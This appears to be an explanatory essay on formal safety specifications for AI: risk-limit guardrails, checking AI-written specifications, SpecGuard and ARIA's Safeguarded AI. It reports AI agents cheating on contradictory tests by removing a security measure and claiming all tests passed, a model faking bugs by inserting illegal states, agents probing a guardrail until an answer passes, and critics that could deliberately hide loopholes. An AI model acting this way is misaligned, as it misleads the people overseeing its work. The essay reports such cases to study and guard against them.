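Log-odds make the rule much stricter about rare harms than about common ones. With the same threshold, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a risk from 1 to 1.2 in a million, but release one that raised a risk from 10 to 10.5 per cent. The second answer adds 25,000 times as much risk. This may be sensible for catastrophes, which ought to be very unlikely to begin with. (The paper also proposes a floor on probabilities, and changes below it would not count.)

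Small increases can also add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases accumulated, a risk of one in a million would rise to about 2 per cent. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole deployment and suggests dividing it among the answers as a risk budget. It leaves most of the details to future work.

The paper's safety theorem covers only one danger, which is that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine to bring about $H$ despite the guardrail. Several other dangers are out of scope:

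- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and data that don't reveal the relevant hazards;
- misuse by people, and queries designed to trick the system;
- the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and of several predictors interacting.

The paper also does not settle which event $H$ should describe. It acknowledges that a description able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem alone. It argues that $H$ need not be that good here, because $H$ appears only in the guardrail and the predictor is not trained to bring about or prevent any outcome. This is an advantage over training an AI to avoid $H$. But an agent that keeps proposing answers until one passes puts the guardrail under optimisation pressure again. The 2024 paper already listed a similar worry, that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

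### Ways to recover some usefulness

The simplest response is to give the AI a bounded task. A DNA synthesiser that makes only cleared sequences is useful as long as those sequences include the ones its customers need. Less risk also accumulates over a short task. If each of 1,000 steps has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, the probability that all of them are safe is 99.9 per cent. People could try to divide an open-ended job into many bounded ones, but they would also have to check the combination, because tasks that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, as with the two car chargers that overloaded a shared cable.

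For longer tasks, φ can limit the total risk rather than require it to be zero. A total limit is also more flexible than a limit on each step. Suppose an AI may take a total risk of 1 per cent over a million steps. Dividing this equally would limit each step to a risk of one in a hundred million, which would forbid a step with a risk of one in 10,000 even if it would save many lives. With a total limit, the AI could take 50 such steps and use only half of its allowance.

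People still have to choose the limit and find out whether the system meets it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and think society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. They calculate that testing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that engineers would have to repeat the testing after every change to the planning software. Engineers therefore have to rely mainly on a model to estimate whether a system meets such a low limit, and any error in the model carries over to the estimate.

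Another reply is that refusing to act can do harm, and that φ should count this harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about an overdose. The person has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying if it answers and a one-in-100 chance if it doesn't. A rule that forbade any answer with a risk above one in 10,000 would block the answer. If $H$ includes deaths that follow from silence, LawZero's rule would allow it, because the rule compares answering with staying silent. The paper still assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. It states that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a safe default action. Someone then has to choose that default, which was already difficult for the power grid.

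Most losses from refusals are also less dramatic than a death. A report may arrive late, or researchers may find a drug a year later than they could have. To count such losses, φ would have to specify how much ordinary benefits are worth relative to small risks of disaster. It would then cover much more of $W$, which advocates of a partial specification had hoped to avoid.

Developers can instead leave the benefits out of φ and loosen it when the permitted policies aren't useful enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues openly did something like this when they made usefulness one of the three goals of RSS, because overly defensive cars would block traffic and few people would deploy them. This is reasonable for cars, since regulators can compare a proposed limit with the record of human drivers, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

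## Writing and checking specifications with people and AI

Regulators can tighten the specification φ after an accident or loosen it when it forbids too much, but only if they can tell a good specification from a bad one. Only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, so Lahiri wants computers to do as much of the checking as possible and users to answer only the questions that computers can't.

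### Sound and complete specifications

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. A computer can estimate both from example inputs paired with correct outputs, even before anyone has written the program. For soundness, it checks that the specification accepts every pair. For completeness, it alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects.

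GPT-4's specification for the elements that two lists have in common, which experts had rated "strong", does well on the first check and badly on the second. Let $a$ and $b$ be the input lists and $r$ the output. The specification required that $r$ contain no duplicates and that

$$\text{for every } x:\quad x\in r \;\Rightarrow\; x\in a \text{ and } x\in b.$$

If $a$ is [1, 2, 3] and $b$ is [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3], and the specification accepts it. Suppose the computer tries four altered outputs: [2, 5], [2, 2], [2] and the empty list. The specification rejects the first because 5 is not in both lists, and the second because it repeats a number. It accepts the other two, so its completeness score is 50 per cent. The repaired specification, with $\Leftrightarrow$ in place of $\Rightarrow$, rejects all four.

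The score depends on which alterations the computer tries. If it had swapped in only numbers from outside the lists, the faulty specification would have scored 100 per cent. Lahiri wants the alterations to resemble mistakes that people and AI make. Finding such alterations is harder than collecting correct examples.

Even the repaired specification isn't right for every user. If $a$ is 1, 2, 2 and $b$ is 2, 2, 3, it requires the output to contain a single 2. It is unsound for a user who wants both copies, and the formula doesn't show which output a given user wants.

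### Asking the user about concrete cases

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, asks users this kind of question. It has a language model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs. It might then ask whether the output for the last two lists should be 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps the duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, those using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without it.

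The study was small and used benchmark exercises, but the gain was large. The method is also easy for users because they judge one example at a time and never have to read a formula. However, they see only cases where the candidates differ, so they have no chance to correct a wrong assumption that all the candidates share. Lahiri adds that producing enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs.

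### Learning a specification from behaviour

Another approach is to watch what people do and infer a reward function that explains it. The difficulty is that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between options A and B, and A is worth $\Delta$ more to them than B. A common model gives the probability of choosing A as

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

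where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. If they choose A 88 per cent of the time, $\beta\Delta$ is about 2. That fits a $\Delta$ of 2 with a $\beta$ of 1, and equally a $\Delta$ of 0.5 with a $\beta$ of 4. It also fits a $\Delta$ of −2 with a $\beta$ of −1, which describes someone who prefers B and usually acts against that preference.

Watching more choices of this kind would improve the estimate of the product but would never separate $\beta$ from $\Delta$. The first two explanations differ only in scale, which does little harm until the system has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. The third would lead an AI to give the person the opposite of what they chose. That explanation seems absurd in general but describes some smokers quite well. Ruling it out requires an assumption about how good people are at getting what they want, and many learning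 methods are very sensitive to that assumption.

Behaviour is also weak evidence of what people want in situations they have never faced. A driver who slows down for pedestrians may care about them or may only fear prosecution. Records of ordinary driving fit both explanations, but an AI that could avoid detection would act very differently if its specification assumed the second.

### Logical formulas with learned words

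A compromise is to write the logic by hand and let neural networks supply the meanings of difficult words. This is level 4 on the advocates' scale of safety specifications. For a driverless car, φ might be

$$\text{for every object } x \text{ and time } t:\quad \text{not }\big(\mathrm{Person}(x) \text{ and } \mathrm{Hit}(x,t)\big),$$

where Person is a network that has learned from labelled images. Anyone can read the formula and object that it leaves out dogs. Engineers can also test Person separately on new images, which is much easier than testing an entire reward function.

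But a proof of this φ shows only that the car never hits anything the network classifies as a person. If the network fails to recognise someone in a carnival costume, the car can hit them without violating the specification. The tests of the digit classifier showed that accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence that a network has no such gaps once an optimiser is searching for them.

### How well AI writes specifications

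AI can also draft the formulas. This works well when people have already agreed on a detailed text. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents turned written standards for network protocols into formal specifications and produced verified code for reading 20 formats.

Meaning can get lost when the source is vaguer. Rehan and colleagues had a language model list the conditions for merging safely into heavy traffic and translate them into logic. One condition was that the driver maintains control of the vehicle. The model translated this into a formula meaning that a vehicle does not collide if it keeps a safe distance in front and behind and does not change lanes. A merging car changes lanes, so the formula requires nothing of it. The formula for keeping enough distance to merge safely applies only when traffic is *not* dense, so it requires nothing in heavy traffic either. Rehan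 and colleagues thought the translation had preserved the meaning. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models do much better.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave AI agents 581 programming-contest problems and asked for a specification of each, not a solution. They tested the results on official examples and on "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 57.8 per cent. It would have scored 76.6 per cent if the tests had only checked that specifications accept what they should, so for nearly a fifth of the problems its only detected fault was accepting something wrong. (Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the opposite way round from Lahiri.)

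Writing a specification also seems to be a different skill from solving the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

In those tasks the agents had no program to look at. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models both a requirement and a program, without telling them whether the program was right. 903 of the programs were wrong, so a faithful specification should have made verification fail. GPT-5.5 and two other models each wrote a specification that the researchers could confirm as faithful for only about a quarter of these programs.

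That figure makes the danger look greater than it was, because many of the other specifications contained syntax errors, failed verification for the wrong reason or were too complicated to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote only 33 that were known to let a faulty program pass, fewer than 4 per cent. But 27 of the 33 followed the program's mistake, and the other six were simply too weak. The models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, which probably lowered their scores.

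One of the correct programs calculates the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure of order $n$ as $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the prover accepted it immediately. When it was also given the requirement, which describes building the figure layer by layer, it wrote a layer-by-layer definition. This was closer to what the user had asked for, but the prover couldn't show that it matched the formula. The easiest specification to prove may therefore be one that repeats the program, but such a proof doesn't show whether the program is right.

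*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) warns against reading too much into a failed proof, because the specification may be wrong, the prover may be too weak or the proof may be too hard to find. It treats a successful proof as reliable evidence. Such a proof does show that the program matches its specification, but the 27 copied mistakes show that both can be wrong. Repeated revision doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise its specifications for faulty programs, the share of faithful specifications peaked after the first revision and then fell.

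Specifications can also go wrong in the precondition, the part that defines which inputs they cover. If a specification for sorting covers only the empty list, a program that returns every list unchanged will satisfy it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore scores preconditions separately from requirements on the output, so that each fault shows what needs repair.

### SpecGuard

One way to stop an AI from copying a mistake is to hide the source of the mistake from it. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) did this in *SpecGuard* to find coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. AI agents that receive such tasks often cheat instead of reporting the problem. In one case, the description asked for a security measure, but a corrupted test failed code that included it, so the agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

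SpecGuard uses three AI agents. One writes a Lean specification from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. Another translates the tests into Lean. The third writes a connector that runs the specification on each test's inputs and compares the results with what the test requires. If they conflict, Lean checks a proof that no program can satisfy both the formal specification and the formal tests.

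Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard produced a certificate (a Lean-checked proof of conflict) for 51.1 per cent of the tasks. With Claude Fable 5, it detected 72.8 per cent of the conflicts, some of them only by running the specification. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the tasks directly, by majority vote over five attempts. This method approved 39.8 per cent of the broken tasks, while SpecGuard approved 8.1 per cent with the same model. Much of the difference arose because SpecGuard returned "inconclusive" for 34.9 per cent of the broken tasks. SpecGuard also raised false alarms on 6.0 per cent of unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3 per cent for direct judging.

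Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts, none of which were caused by the proof checker. The connector, which is meant to make two formal texts refer to the same thing, caused 69 per cent of them, the specification 20 per cent and the translation of the tests 8 per cent. So connecting the two texts was the hardest part, even with a description and a set of tests to work from.

A human reviewer also checked 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one of the bad ones, the corrupted test required that saving a picture produce an error. The connector should have compared this requirement with the specification, but it returned "false" without using the requirement at all. The verdict happened to be right and Lean accepted the proof, but the proof would have been the same whatever the test required.

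SpecGuard did much better on small problems. For 187 contest-style tasks that already had human-written specifications, it wrote 180 specifications that Lean could prove equivalent to the human ones. In the larger software projects, 51 of the 349 altered tests concerned behaviour missing from the description. "Inconclusive" was the right answer for those tests, because even a better AI could not have settled them from the description.

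### Checking the AI that does the checking

People could have one AI draft the specification and another criticise it, but they would need a reason to trust the critic. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, it approved 49, or about 26 per cent. Three critics that each missed 26 per cent of faults would together miss fewer than 2 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 26 per cent if they all missed the same faults.

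*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) tested whether people can judge a specification by having several AI systems implement it independently and checking whether the results agree. It concluded that agreement alone is not enough. Models may agree because they fill gaps in the specification in the same way.

But people can check a fault that a critic reports without trusting the critic. If it reports that the empty list satisfies the specification, for example, anyone can quickly check this. People need to trust the critic only when it reports no faults. To estimate how much to trust it then, they can plant faults and count how many it finds, much as Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests on purpose. This works for honest mistakes, but a critic that deliberately hid a particular loophole could still report every planted fault.

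The methods that worked best all relied at some point on something other than an AI's opinion, such as a contestant's hack, a user's answer or a running program. Specula, a system by Cheng and colleagues that writes specifications for existing software, shows how much this can help. It had to revise its invariants in 36 of the 48 systems it examined. For a network link with two gateways, its first invariant was that the gateways are never both on standby. The search for violations kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as the moment when one gateway hands over to the other. Each time, Specula could compare the supposed violation with what the real code does, and it reached a correct invariant after four revisions.

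Even this kind of check depends on how the AI carries it out. When Specula used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model faked six bugs by inserting illegal states into the running system. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, faked none with the same instructions.

### ARIA's plans

Ammann expects more to depend on specifications as AI takes over proving. In the May 2026 plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann wrote that trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, so people have to understand and audit both with particular care. The programme's goal is for a small human team to be able to direct and check a much larger group of AI agents.

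It is funding research on tools for elicitation, or helping people work out and express what they want, including knowledge that is hard to put into words or spread across several groups. Other tools would help people audit a specification by showing them unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. TiCoder's question about duplicates is a small example of both.

The approach assumes that AI can help a great deal even if people don't trust it blindly. Ammann acknowledges that how much it helps still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. So Ammann doesn't claim that the programme has escaped the regress. A proof checker removes the need to trust the AI that finds a proof, but people still rely partly on AI to notice what is missing from the specification.

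### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Elicitation can also reveal that people want different things. Ammann's plan treats this as a question for social science as well as mathematics. It proposes ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, and bargaining formulas to combine their preferences.

An invented example shows what such a formula can settle. A town and a company have to agree on a risk limit for an AI that runs a chemical plant, and they value the options as follows:

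| Risk limit | Value to the town | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 2 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 |
| Loose | 2 | 9 |

The best-known bargaining formula, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the sides' gains over having no agreement and selects the option with the largest product. Suppose the company may not use the AI without the town's consent, and that having no agreement is worth 5 to the town and 0 to the company. The strict limit wins, with a product of 4 × 2 = 8 against 1 × 6 = 6 for the moderate one, while the loose limit would leave the town worse off than no agreement. If the company may go ahead without consent, and no agreement is worth 0 to the town and 5 to the company, the loose limit wins, again by 8 to 6.

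The preferences are the same in both cases, but the result changes because the law gives the power to refuse to a different side. Somebody has to decide which side has this power before anyone applies the formula, and that decision is another choice of baseline. People who can't take part, such as those not yet born, have no power to refuse unless someone represents them.

Ammann wants specifications to be close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection, with institutions that people can hold to account and challenge. A regulator would also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use. These are research aims, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

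### From small programs to society

The most encouraging results come from tasks where people already agree on the right answer. A programming contest has official tests and a judge who rules on disputed outputs. Cheng and colleagues treat a system's code, documents and history as the ground truth, and the evidence cited for about 87 per cent of Specula's invariants is the code or its comments. An AI that drafted a specification of social harm from existing practice would copy practices that many people consider harmful, much as GPT-5.5 copied errors from faulty programs. Laws and safety standards are a better source, but they are incomplete and people disagree about them too.

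Counterexamples are also harder to judge when they concern society. A programmer can see at once whether 2, 2 is the output they wanted. With an AI's policy, people might have to judge whether the changes it would make to an economy over 30 years were acceptable. Most would have to rely on a summary, probably written by an AI, that could leave out something they would have objected to. They also couldn't run the policy to check the prediction, whereas Specula can run code to check whether a bug is real.

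Many uses of AI fall between these extremes. For a power grid, engineers can simulate failures, operators can recognise a bad response and a regulator has the authority to set the acceptable blackout rate. AI could help a great deal with writing and testing the grid's specification. But nobody has comparable authority to answer as the user of a specification meant to protect all of humanity.
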